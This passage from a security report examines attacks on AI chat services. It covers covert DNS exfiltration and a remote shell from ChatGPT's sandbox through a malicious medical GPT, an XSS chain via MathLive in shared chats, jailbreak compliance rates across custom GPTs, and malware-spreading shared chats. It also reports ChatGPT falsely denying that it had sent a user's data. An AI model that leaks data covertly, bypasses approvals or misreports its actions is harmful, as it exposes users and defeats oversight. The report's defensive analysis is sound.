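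Each lookup can carry only a little data because a domain name can have at most 253 characters. If 200 of them carry data, in a code that turns every five bytes into eight characters, one lookup moves 125 bytes. A medical assessment of 1,000 characters would take eight lookups, while a 300-kilobyte PDF would take about 2,400. Check Point does not give the speed of its own channel, but an attacker would probably want the model to read a document first and send only the important part, since that would take fewer lookups. The researchers say the model's conclusions may also be more valuable to a thief than the original file.

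An attacker could start the leak by getting the victim to paste a prompt into a chat, after which every new message might leak. Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise the prompt as a way to unlock ChatGPT's paid features. People would then expect long, unreadable passages in it and be less likely to question them. In a custom GPT, the attacker doesn't need this pretext because they can put the instruction in the GPT's configuration or files.

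### The "personal doctor"

To show what a malicious GPT could do, Check Point built one that acted as a personal doctor. In the demonstration, the user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, then described some symptoms and asked for help with the results.

The GPT read the file and gave an assessment, but it also secretly sent the patient's name and the assessment to the researchers' server through name lookups. No approval dialog appeared, because the GPT did not use an Action, and the conversation contained no warning.

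The user then asked whether ChatGPT had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location, although the researchers' server had already received the data.

The attack could reach anything the user typed or uploaded in that conversation. The later cross-account demonstration reached more, because ChatGPT also searched a connected mailbox. But people tell a medical assistant a lot even without connecting anything. The victim also had less reason to be suspicious than Rehberger's tic-tac-toe player, since users have to share their results with a GPT that interprets blood tests.

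### Why the model did not treat this as a transfer

According to Check Point, the model operated as if its sandbox could not send data out, which is also how OpenAI described the sandbox. A model may refuse to post someone's medical records to an unknown website, but only if it detects that a step will send them there. Here the step was code that looked up some names in a sandbox that supposedly had no outside connection.

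The approval dialog failed for a related reason. OpenAI had built it for Actions, and name lookups had no such dialog. The model's caution and the user's chance to refuse both depended on the same belief about the sandbox, so neither offered any protection when that belief proved wrong.

The false denial probably had the same cause. When a user asks ChatGPT what it has done, the model writes an answer from the text in its context, without consulting a record of network traffic. The context may have included the code that made the lookups, but if the model did not recognise them as a transfer, it would not have reported one. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* likewise describes ChatGPT as "seemingly unaware" of what had happened.

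The maker of a malicious GPT can also tell it what to say about privacy, and Check Point does not say whether its instructions did so. The demonstration therefore cannot show whether the GPT denied the transfer by mistake or because it was instructed to. Researchers could find out by asking the same question many times, with and without an instruction to deny the transfer. Whatever the reason for the denial, the patient had asked the right question, and the answer made the theft harder to discover. Only the application's own record of every tool call and outside connection could have given a reliable answer.

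### What the remote shell added

Check Point also used the channel to open a remote shell, a command line that someone operates from another computer. A program in the sandbox read commands from the replies to its lookups, ran them, and sent the results back in new lookups.

The sandbox is meant for running code, but normally the model writes that code and can refuse a harmful request, and ChatGPT's safety checks apply to whatever the model shows the user. Here, the attacker needed the model's help only to start the program. After that, commands from the shell bypassed the model, and their results went straight to the attacker without appearing in the chat.

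The shell probably gave the attacker access to any files in that sandbox, including the user's uploads. Check Point does not report that the shell gave access to other users' sandboxes or the rest of OpenAI's systems. The shell alone would not have opened a connected mailbox, because the mailbox was outside the sandbox.

When Check Point reported the problem, OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying cause itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. Infosecurity Magazine says it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw against real users. It is also unclear how long the sandbox had allowed these lookups or how long OpenAI had known about them. The fix closed only this route, and about four months later Check Point found the shared package store.

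### What surveys found about risks to users

Rehberger and Check Point showed what a hostile maker could do, but not how many makers had done it. Several research teams have examined large numbers of published GPTs. Some studied what makers collect from users, while others studied what users can get out of GPTs, and the percentages from the two kinds of study are easy to confuse.

In May 2024, Wu and colleagues gathered 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 different Actions in them to study what data GPT makers collect. Only 4.6% of the GPTs, about 5,500, had any Actions. Of these, 9.1% collected passwords, access tokens or other security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits.

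That figure covers only about 500 GPTs, or 0.4% of the whole collection, and most of them asked for API keys, the codes that let one program use another. About 40 GPTs, or 0.7% of those with Actions, collected passwords. One of them, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, told users it needed their password for OAuth, although that sign-in method normally lets people connect an account without sharing the password.

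Collecting more data than necessary was more common than collecting passwords. A recipe GPT called Healthy Chef had one Action for finding recipes and another for advertising. The recipe service received the ingredients and dietary preferences, while the advertising service received the user's whole question, including health details. A GPT's Actions share the same context, so one service may receive information that the user meant for another.

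Users also had little chance of learning about this in advance. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not list a GPT's Actions for users, and that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy, though nearly half disclosed more than half of what they collected. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) reports that 29.27% of Actions, mostly lesser-known services, collected too much sensitive data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an audit by Carrillo and colleagues, who found that for over 37% of GPTs, they could not properly match the data sent with the data disclosed.

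Wu and colleagues studied the Actions' written specifications without running the Actions. This is a sensible way to study thousands of services, but it works only if makers describe what they collect. It also assumes that a GPT can contact outside services only through Actions, as does *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Rehberger's GPT had already used another route, a hidden image that would not have appeared in any specification. Check Point's name lookups, which needed only the ability to run code, would not have appeared in one either. In Wu and colleagues' collection, 53% of GPTs could run code, more than ten times as many as had Actions. Most of them were surely harmless, but a survey of Actions could not have found the exceptions.

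### What surveys found about risks to makers

Other researchers posed as dishonest users, mainly to test whether a GPT would reveal its instructions, which its maker may regard as a trade secret. In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to extract the configurations of the 10,000 most popular GPTs. They found that people could easily obtain nearly 90% of the instructions, and that many GPTs were copies or near-copies of others.

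Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested a wider range of weaknesses. They used a program to send GPTs seven kinds of hostile request and recorded whether each GPT complied.

| What the researchers tried to get | Share of GPTs that complied | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited instructions, through a role-play story | 96.51% | The public |
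| The GPT's own instructions | 92.90% | The maker |
| A phishing email | 91.22% | People who receive it |
| A deceptive message based on someone's social media | 80.08% | People who receive it |
| Code that records keystrokes | 69.47% | People whose computers run it |
| Pirate software sites, through reverse psychology | 51.38% | Software companies |
| A new persona that ignores the rules | 5.98% | Depends on what the user asks next |

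According to the paper's summary, over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. This figure doesn't show how many are unsafe to use, because none of the seven tests checked whether a GPT secretly passed on its users' data. A GPT could keep every conversation private despite failing all seven, or pass them all and still send out user data the way Check Point's doctor did.

The sample is also smaller than it first appears, though still large. The paper gives a total of 14,904 GPTs, but the counts in its results add up to 4,648, because the researchers took only 200 GPTs from each of two large categories. The paper contradicts itself in places. It gives the share of GPTs that revealed their instructions as both 92.20% and 92.90%, and the detailed counts support the higher figure. One passage says 31.36% of GPTs failed all seven tests, but the counts show that 31.36% failed six and 2.47%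 failed all seven.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also concluded that customisation makes ChatGPT less secure. They sent the same requests to eight of OpenAI's standard models, which complied less often than the custom GPTs, though ChatGPT-4 still failed three of the seven tests. To find out which model each GPT used, the researchers asked some of the GPTs. Like the doctor's denial, the answers are weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about the system it runs in.

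*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) also examines attacks by users, but in live conversations. It mentions one project that looks for misuse by GPT makers instead, GPTracker by Shen and colleagues, which searches the GPT store.

OpenAI hides a GPT's instructions from users, but if nine out of ten GPTs will disclose them on request, a suspicious user or an independent auditor could often read them and look for a hidden task. Finding none would be only modest reassurance, because a maker with something to hide would have the strongest reason to prevent disclosure, and the GPT might not have revealed all of its instructions.

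## The shared ChatGPT page that ran code in the reader's account

Most of the attacks so far worked only if ChatGPT followed a stranger's instruction. In October 2026 researchers at the security firm Parameter built a shared conversation that could read a visitor's private chats without relying on the visitor's ChatGPT. The visitor had to open the link while signed in, but did not have to send a message. Mukul Goyal's *Do the Math* (2026) explains how the attack worked. Parameter published it on 28 October, two days after OpenAI finished fixing the flaw.

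### How a browser keeps sites apart

People often have their email, their bank and several unfamiliar websites open in the same browser. Each site can send code, usually JavaScript, for the browser to run. To stop one site's code from reading another site's data, the browser gives every page an origin, which combines the protocol, domain name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, code can read only pages that share its origin.

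When someone signs in to ChatGPT, the browser keeps proof of the sign-in, and ChatGPT's own code uses it to fetch that person's conversations. Any other code running with chatgpt.com as its origin can do the same. Attackers therefore try to get their code into a trusted site's pages, which is called cross-site scripting (XSS). It is a form of code injection, in which software runs a stranger's text as a program. XSS is much older than chat assistants. Willison noted a textbook case on Twitter in 2009, when a script in one user's profile copied itself into the profiles of other signed-in users.

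ChatGPT particularly needs protection because it writes web pages on request. A user can ask for a small calculator, and a feature called Preview turns the HTML, the language that describes web pages, into a working page inside the chat. Since that page can contain any code, OpenAI shows it in a frame, a page embedded in another page. The frame comes from a separate web address, and the browser applies extra restrictions to it. Programmers also call this a sandbox, but it is in the user's browser and is separate from the container where ChatGPT runs code.

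The design follows advice that dates to at least 2008, when Willison recommended that sites serve user-uploaded files from an entirely different domain, where hostile code could reach nothing worth stealing.

### From a graph to a private chat

Isolation kept Goyal's code in the preview from reading the ChatGPT page around it. But browsers let frames from different sites send each other messages. Goyal compares this to a mail slot, through which someone who can't enter the building can still push a letter. The browser gives the receiving page the origin of each message, and the page's code has to check that origin before acting on the message.

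The message worked because of an unrelated feature, ChatGPT's interactive graphs. To draw one, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a library of ready-made code for mathematics, into the main page. MathLive has an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas, and it accepted messages about that keyboard from any sender. One type of message could replace the keyboard's layout, and the layout could contain HTML.

Goyal's preview sent two messages. The first contained a new keyboard layout with his HTML in it, and the second was a command for MathLive to show the keyboard. MathLive then put his HTML into the real ChatGPT page. A MathLive function that looked as if it might remove anything dangerous only marked the HTML as trusted, without changing it.

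This alone did not run code, because browsers do not automatically run scripts inserted this way. Goyal's HTML instead created a new frame and supplied its contents. A browser gives such a frame the origin of the page that created it unless the page sandboxes the frame, which MathLive did not do. The new frame therefore counted as part of chatgpt.com.

The remaining obstacle was ChatGPT's content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load scripts from. The policy blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address, which other sites use to get information about videos, can return its answer as a script that starts with a name the requester chooses. YouTube rejected the name Goyal sent, but it returned the error as a script too, with his text at the beginning. The browser ran the script because it came from an approved site.

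The attacker's code could now use the same internal services as ChatGPT's own page. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the code read the session token, a temporary credential that shows a user has signed in. It then listed the victim's recent conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent an excerpt to an outside server.

Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, says the attack sent the data out in a request for an image, much as the 2023 attacks did. OpenAI's filter for image addresses probably made no difference, because it was built to check images in ChatGPT's answers and this request came from the attacker's own code.

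RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку* says the script stole all of the victim's private messages. The published tests went no further than the private chat, so the article overstates what the researchers did, though perhaps not what an attacker could have done. According to Goyal, the code could take essentially any action on the site as the victim, including reading files and changing the account. In principle, it could also have sent ChatGPT a message in the victim's name, asking it to search a connected mailbox. Any approval card would then have appeared on a page the attacker's code controlled.

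### Getting the attack into one link

The first working version was not very practical. It sent the messages from a ChatGPT app that the researchers controlled, so a victim would have had to connect or use that app first.

Goyal next put the code in an HTML file attached to a conversation. ChatGPT opened the file in the same kind of preview, and the attack worked until he published the conversation. The public copy kept the attachment but lost the graph, so ChatGPT did not load MathLive and the page had no listener for the messages. He fixed this by putting both parts in the conversation itself, first a real graph and then a preview of HTML that ChatGPT had written. The public link preserved both.

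In the most reliable version, the victim opened the link and clicked the ordinary Preview button once. Goyal later found how to mark the HTML so that ChatGPT opened the preview automatically, which made it a one-click attack. He repeated this version three times in a separate account, and the test code ran after about four and a half seconds. These runs show that the attack was repeatable, but not how often it would have failed with other people's browsers and connections.

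The victim had little to notice. The test displayed an alert to show that the code had run, which a real attacker would leave out. The preview opened by itself, which might have seemed odd. The maths keyboard also had to open, but the attacker controlled its layout and could probably have made it inconspicuous. Reading the shared chat for a few seconds could be enough for this attack to work, whereas the hidden-task attack did not affect a reader who closed the chat without writing anything.

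### The repair

Parameter reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. Most of the dates below come from KIberblick, and Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports the change to MathLive.

| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 | Parameter found that MathLive's messages could put HTML into the live ChatGPT page |
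| 18 | Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI |
| 21 | OpenAI reproduced it and raised its severity from P2 to P1 |
| 22–23 | OpenAI fixed one of ChatGPT's two web versions and changed the script policy to block part of the attack |
| 26 | OpenAI had fixed both versions; it closed the report and paid $5,000 |
| 28 | Parameter published its account |
| 31 | MathLive released version 0.111.2 |

P1 is OpenAI's most serious category, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). Willison called the reward "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious".

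OpenAI's main fix was to make ChatGPT reject the messages the attack relied on. The Hacker News points out that blocking only YouTube would have been a poor fix, because a preview could still have put HTML into the main page. An attacker could then have looked for another approved site that returned a usable script, or perhaps just shown a fake sign-in form on the real chatgpt.com.

Parameter traced the problem to three design choices: MathLive did not check who had sent the message, it accepted HTML as part of a keyboard layout, and that HTML could create an unrestricted frame. Changing any of these would have stopped this particular attack. Since version 0.111.2, MathLive has accepted messages only from the page's own origin unless a developer allows others. Other websites that use the library benefit only once they install the new version. Parameter's account had been public for three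 days when that version was released, so a site that showed strangers' content next to MathLive may briefly have been at greater risk.

There is no known case of anyone using the flaw against real users. Infobae writes that Parameter found no evidence of such use, while KIberblick notes that Parameter's report does not say whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier. Neither statement does much to establish whether attackers used it, because Parameter could not search OpenAI's server logs. The researchers tested the theft only between accounts they controlled.

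The length of the exposure is also uncertain. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) announced interactive visual explanations on 10 March. If the graph in Goyal's attack was part of that feature, the vulnerability could have existed for about seven and a half months, but the announcement does not mention MathLive.

### The browser was deceived, not the model

The victim's browser ran a stranger's code as though OpenAI had written it. The attack did not use the victim's ChatGPT to read or steal anything. Because the victim sent no message, the model received no instruction to follow or refuse, so resistance to prompt injection would not have protected the victim.

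The model helped prepare the attack by writing the HTML for the preview in the attacker's own account. OpenAI could train it to refuse such requests, but this would be a weak defence because the attacker was the user in that conversation and could keep rephrasing the request. The code also would not look much like theft, since it only had to send two messages to a maths keyboard.

The difference affects how thoroughly an operator can fix the problem. MathLive needed to check each message's origin against a list of permitted ones, and an attacker can't change the result of that check by rewording the message. According to David C's argument, programmers have no such rule for prompt injection.

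In May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* explains that they started a password reset and asked the assistant to change the account's email address. The assistant sent the confirmation code to the attacker's address, followed by a password reset link. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. The attackers did not need to run code in the owners' browsers, because the assistant could change the email address and did so for the wrong person.

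Meta disabled the assistant's access to these functions the same evening. The Decoder recommends a fixed check outside the model, such as a confirmation sent to the old email address.

Some attacks combine both kinds of flaw. In May 2025 Willison described Omer Mayraz's attack on Duo, the assistant of the programming site GitLab. Mayraz hid a prompt injection in a public project's code that made Duo read a private code change and put it in an image address. He also found that because Duo displayed its answer piece by piece, HTML could get past the filter meant to stop code injection.

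Code injection can also leave a prompt injection behind. *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, an earlier study by the security company Imperva, found that an attacker who ran code in someone's ChatGPT session could change the victim's custom instructions, and ChatGPT would then apply the attacker's text in later conversations. A stolen access token, by contrast, worked for only about two and a half days at the time, after which the attacker would have needed to exploit the victim again. If Goyal's code could change account settings as he says, it could probably have changed custom instructions too. OpenAI's repair would not by itself have removed instructions that an attacker had already planted.

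### Other holes in the chat page

Researchers had found ways to run code in ChatGPT's page before. In Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot*, the attack began when a user clicked a citation to an uploaded file. The researcher first tried to deliver the attack through a shared conversation, but ChatGPT let only the account that had uploaded the file open that file. He then used a public custom GPT, because other accounts could download its attached files. As with Goyal's missing graph, the sharing feature blocked the first attempt more or less by accident, and another part of the product offered a way around the block.

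Shared chats had a simpler version of this flaw until 30 March 2025. According to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG that is sent to victims*, an attacker could put a harmful SVG image in a conversation and share the link. SVG describes a picture in text, much as HTML describes a page, and can contain scripts. The flaw received a severity score of 6.5 out of 10.

The preview had another flaw shortly before Parameter's discovery. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point found a way for a preview to open a new browser window outside its restrictions. ChatGPT intercepted the preview's direct attempts to open windows, but the preview's frame still had permission to open them. The researchers created another frame inside the preview and got an unmodified copy of the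 window-opening function from it. This let data out even under Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to limit such leaks. Check Point says the theft could be zero-click in ChatGPT's desktop app.

OpenAI fixed Check Point's flaw on 18 September, a month before Parameter reported its own. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in the same component. Check Point's flaw let an attacker send chat data out of the preview or show a false update message. Parameter's let the attacker's code run as chatgpt.com, which gave it access to the victim's account. Since a preview cannot read the conversation around it, an attacker using Check Point's flaw would presumably have needed the model to write the chat's contents into the preview first. Resistance to prompt injection might therefore have helped against that attack.

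LibreChat, an open-source program modelled on ChatGPT, had a similar flaw, according to *CVE-2025-66450 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. An attacker could change the address of an icon in a chat and share the chat, so that anyone who viewed it might load a tracker. Version 0.8.1 fixed the flaw.

A more serious flaw affected Open WebUI, a program for using models that run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. TechRadar's *This WebUI vulnerability allows remote code execution* explains that a malicious model server could run JavaScript in the chat page and take over the user's account. The user first had to turn on a feature for connecting to outside servers and add the attacker's address. Version 0.6.35 blocks the attack.

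### Does checking the link's domain help?

Parameter's link was a genuine ChatGPT share on chatgpt.com, so it would have passed the domain check that people are often told to make. Menow's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* points out that checking an address helps people spot false sign-in pages but cannot protect them from harmful content that the real service hosts.

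The genuine domain also made this theft possible. If the attacker had put the same code on a lookalike site, the browser would have kept it away from the victim's ChatGPT session, and the attacker would have had to trick the victim into typing a password. A careful user who checked the domain would have ruled out a lookalike site and then opened the more dangerous link with some confidence.

The domain in the address bar is also a poor guide to what appears on the page. The Hacker News (2026) describes ChatGPhish, a technique that Permiso Security reported in May. An attacker adds text to a web page, and when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise that page, the attacker's links and images can appear in the answer, including a false security alert or a QR code. The user is on the real chatgpt.com, but the links lead elsewhere. Checking each link's domain before clicking would still help, but few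 people can read the address in a QR code without scanning it.

Infobae and RBC-Ukraine both suggest that users review the conversations they have shared. This is sensible for privacy but would not have stopped the attack, because the danger came from a link the victim received, and the stolen chat had never been public. RBC-Ukraine also passes on more useful advice to open unfamiliar shared links in a private browser tab without signing in. Parameter's code would then have had no signed-in session to use. This protection ends if the reader signs in, which they must do to continue a shared conversation in their own account.

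## Shared chats used to spread malware

Since late 2025, criminals have published conversations with ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude that look like help pages and include a command that installs malware. The reader has to copy the command and run it, whereas Parameter's page ran code by itself. Opening an unfamiliar chat without signing in would have stopped Parameter's attack, but it does not protect a reader who follows the chat's advice.

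This attack has known victims, unlike those that Check Point and Parameter demonstrated. It is not strictly prompt injection, because the stranger's instructions are for the reader, whose own assistant plays no part.

### A Mac that was short of disk space

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infection that the security company investigated on 5 December 2025. A Mac user had searched Google for advice on clearing disk space. Two links near the top of the results led to shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, both on the real sites. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, which had numbered steps and assurances that the procedure was safe for personal data. They pasted its command into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands.

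The command downloaded a script that asked for the Mac's password, silently checked that it was correct, and used it to take full control of the computer. The script then installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer that collects valuable data and sends it to the attacker. This version took saved passwords and cookies from browsers, secrets from the Mac's keychain and files from cryptocurrency wallets, and restarted itself whenever the user stopped it. If it found either of two wallet apps, it replaced the app with a fake copy that asked the owner to re-enter their recovery phrase, which is all an attacker needs to empty the wallet.

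AMOS could reach more data than the hidden tasks in earlier attacks could, because it searched the computer itself. It sent what it found straight to the attackers' server, so OpenAI's checks on web addresses and its approval dialogs could not stop the theft, because the data never passed through ChatGPT.

Other investigators found the same method used with other topics. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide for Atlas, OpenAI's browser. In *New AMOS Infection Vector Highlights Risks Around AI Adoption*, Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi of the risk consultancy Kroll traced an infected Mac to a ChatGPT conversation about fixing sound problems, which they found in the victim's browser history.

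### Writing the guide and promoting it

According to Kaspersky, the attackers used carefully written prompts to get a chatbot to produce the guide, then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation before sharing it. Visitors saw the guide without the prompts that had produced it.

Nagar and colleagues tried to recreate the sound guide. They asked ChatGPT for the original prompt, and it gave them a harmless-sounding request for help getting the sound working. When they used a similar prompt, ChatGPT gave a safety warning and no malicious command. They concluded that the attacker had got around ChatGPT's safeguards. Their result fits Kaspersky's explanation, since the attacker may have removed the prompt that produced the command. It also means that an ordinary user who asked ChatGPT about a silent Mac was unlikely to get the malicious command.

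Next, the attacker has to bring people to the page. Huntress attributes its case to search poisoning, the manipulation of search rankings, and found similar results for several other questions about Mac storage. But it also reports that the two links appeared above the ordinary results, where Google usually puts advertisements. Malwarebytes covered the same case under the headline *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025). Kaspersky also found paid ads, as did Nagar and colleagues, so advertising is probably the better explanation for most of this traffic.

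An ad also lets the attacker choose the audience. Someone searching for how to install a program already intends to install something, so the attacker only has to change what they install.

### Why the pages were convincing

These links, like Parameter's, would have passed a domain check. An ad for a fake download site normally shows an odd address, but these ads showed chatgpt.com or claude.ai. The conversation also looked genuine because ChatGPT had produced it, with the headings, numbered steps and reassuring tone that its users see every day.

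The sites labelled the pages as shared conversations. In Kaspersky's case, a line above the chat described it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and "anonymous". A reader who understood the label would have realised that a stranger had published the guide, but someone who had just clicked an ad for Atlas might have taken it for part of OpenAI's website.

On Claude, the label on a shared chat could even help the attacker. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes a shared chat whose creator chose "Apple Support" as a display name. Anthropic's banner, meant to warn readers that the content came from another user, described the page as "a copy of a chat between Claude and Apple Support", which made the content look like official advice.

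It is less clear how much the chatbot's style adds to the effect of the trusted domain, which may account for most of the attacks' success. Criminals have long put malicious pages on trusted sites, and Kaspersky gives Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub as examples. In February 2026 a group that had been using Claude pages also put its instructions on Evernote, a note-taking service. None of these reports compares how often people follow the same command on a chatbot's page and on an ordinary page.

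### What security software could see

ClickFix attacks trick people into running a harmful command themselves. The name comes from fake error messages and "prove you are human" tests that offered a command as the fix. Huntress initially said its December case was not ClickFix because it involved no such test, while Kaspersky called its own case a variation of ClickFix. The distinction makes little technical difference, since the user runs the command either way.

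Gatekeeper is Apple's main defence against unfamiliar programs. When a browser downloads an app, macOS marks the file, and Gatekeeper checks it before it opens. Gatekeeper does not inspect commands typed into Terminal, and macOS does not mark the files they download, so the user sees no warning.

Other tools also have trouble detecting these attacks. A web filter registers a visit to a trusted domain. The malware's address is encoded in Base64, so a reader can't recognise it at a glance and a simple filter can't detect it. In the later Claude case, the server produced a slightly different first script for each victim, which defeats software that looks for copies of known files. The command also looks normal to many programmers, because Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs, officially asks its users to paste in a line that downloads and runs a script.

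Security software can still detect the attack once the attacker's code is running. Huntress recommends watching for behaviour such as a script that asks for the user's password and then tests it in the background. Stopping the code early could still protect the data.

Kaspersky suggests that anyone unsure about a command ask a chatbot what it does, and found that ChatGPT usually answers this well. Asking in a new chat would be safer than continuing the shared one, where the model's context would include the attacker's version of events.

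### The move to Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the ad-blocking company AdGuard found Google ads for Homebrew that led to artifacts on claude.ai. An artifact is a document or small web page that a user makes with Claude and can publish at a link. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* notes that the warning about user-made content was in small print and did not appear on phones.

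One artifact, promoted by ads, had about 10,000 views when AdGuard began monitoring it on 11 February. Anthropic took it down 16 hours after AdGuard reported it, by which time it had about 21,000 views. A second page was still up when AdGuard published its findings.

In May, attackers also began using shared Claude conversations. On 10 May, Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at Trendyol Group, reported one such campaign, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026). Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* followed one operation from 8 April to 14 June. The attackers began with imitation download pages on GitLab's free hosting service, started using Claude chats on 6 May, and used only those by 21 May. Their malware, an infostealer called MacSync, first checked the Mac for a Russian keyboard layout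 and stopped if it found one.

Trend Micro calls the switch a significant escalation because defenders no longer had a suspicious domain to block. It recorded fewer visits after the switch, about 13 a day from 21 May compared with about 68 a day in the four weeks before the switch. The attackers may have spent less on ads, or the Claude pages may have persuaded a larger share of visitors, but visit counts alone are not enough to tell which.

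After Trend Micro reported the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the malicious chats. It was also working on further protections for the sharing feature, but attackers kept using the method. Cyber Security News reports that the security company Zscaler traced 22 Google ad campaigns leading to such chats between 12 and 19 June. In mid-July another Mac user searched for a way to install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and clicked an ad for the "Apple Support" chat.

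Huntress could tell from the browser history that the July victim had come through an ad, because Google adds tracking codes to the addresses of pages people reach through ads. This attack required more from the victim than a single paste. The malware also prompted them to give Terminal access to the whole disk and restart Terminal, then kept prompting for their password until they typed the right one. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* says the victim shut the Mac down when things began to look wrong. The investigators had to get copies of the malware from the attackers' servers.

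Attackers also continued to use ChatGPT's sharing features. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes LLMShare, a campaign that the company Push Security disclosed on 29 May. The attackers used a shared page on chatgpt.com to display their own HTML, which imitated a notice that ChatGPT was too busy and urged visitors to download a desktop app from a fake ChatGPT site. Push Security found that the fake site showed automated scanners a harmless page about an unrelated company. The payload was unconfirmed, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* reports that researchers suspected an infostealer.

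### How many people were affected

Several companies published large numbers, but they counted different things.

| Date | What people visited | Count | What the count means |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | False GitHub pages linked from shared ChatGPT chats | 18,100 | Clicks on "Copy", from the attackers' own tracking system, which Sophos queried |
| February 2026 | Two Claude artifacts | About 25,000 | Views on the pages' own counters, which AdGuard read |
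| February 2026 | Claude artifacts and a parallel version of the attack | Over 15,600 | "Exposed users" identified by Moonlock Lab, as Anvilogic reports |
| May–June 2026 | Shared Claude chats | 626 | Visits that Trend Micro recorded |

*進化する悪意*, a Japanese-language post by the British security company Sophos, explains that the attackers' pages reported each click on the "Copy" button to a bot on the messaging service Telegram. Sophos queried the same tracking system and found 3,512 clicks by 15 December and 18,100 three days later, excluding repeat clicks from the same internet address. People who copied the command went further than those who only opened the page, but they may not have run it.

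Adding the two February figures together would probably count many people twice, because Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026) describes the same kind of attack in the same month. Trend Micro's headline figure of over 2,000 "victims" is misleading because it is a count of visits, about three quarters of which went to the GitLab pages. That total is probably low, since a security company normally sees only part of the traffic to someone else's website.

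Investigators have described far fewer confirmed infections, including those of the Huntress customers in December and July and the Mac with the sound problem. Huntress also found the July malware on a second Mac, but does not say whether that user had come from a shared chat. Most people with an infected home computer never call an investigator, so the true number is surely higher, but these sources are not enough to estimate it.

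### Private chats in search results

Some months before the malware reports, shared chats posed a different risk, to the people who had published them. A shared chat is an ordinary web page, so if a search engine finds its address and the site allows indexing, it can appear in search results for anyone to read.

In 2025 ChatGPT's sharing window included a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search could find about 4,500 shared conversations. Some discussed mental health, relationships or work in enough detail to suggest who had written them. Chats became searchable only if the user ticked the box, but some people had evidently ticked it without understanding it, perhaps because they only wanted to send a link to a friend.

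OpenAI removed the option within about a day. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. He said the company was also working to remove the indexed chats from search engines. These steps could not delete copies that others had already made, and 404 Media soon reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

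In August 2025 Forbes reported a larger case, in which Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could index, and xAI had not told users this. The chats included medical questions, uploaded files and at least one password. Huntress notes that reporters later found private Claude conversations in Google and Bing.

These exposures did not require an attacker, a malicious command or a deceived reader. OpenAI could protect people who had shared chats carelessly by keeping those chats out of search results, but that did little to stop the malware campaigns a few months later, because an ad can send people to a page that no search engine has indexed. Where search engines do index shared chats, an attacker may not need an ad. Huntress points out that people could find a malicious Claude chat without one, although the attackers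 in its July case had bought an ad.

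## Links that open a chat with a prompt already in it

A prompt link contains a stranger's words in its web address. When someone clicks the link, the assistant opens a new chat in that person's account and puts the words in the message box. Some assistants have also sent them to the model immediately, as if the user had typed them and pressed Enter. An operator can delete a malicious shared chat because it is a page on the operator's own site, but a prompt link has no such page to delete.

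Microsoft (2026) lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that accept such links. The links have ordinary uses, such as a website button that opens a chat about the page or a saved shortcut to a question someone asks often.

A prompt link that runs by itself allows a one-click attack, because the stranger has already written the victim's message. The text also has the authority of a user message. In a shared conversation, the stranger's instructions are in the earlier turns and do nothing until the reader sends a message. If the assistant only fills in the box and waits, the link is closer to a prompt copied from a website, since the user can read it before sending it.

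A link holds less text than a shared chat, but this hardly limits attackers, because they can use the prompt to tell the assistant to open a web page and follow the instructions there.

### Buttons that promote a company

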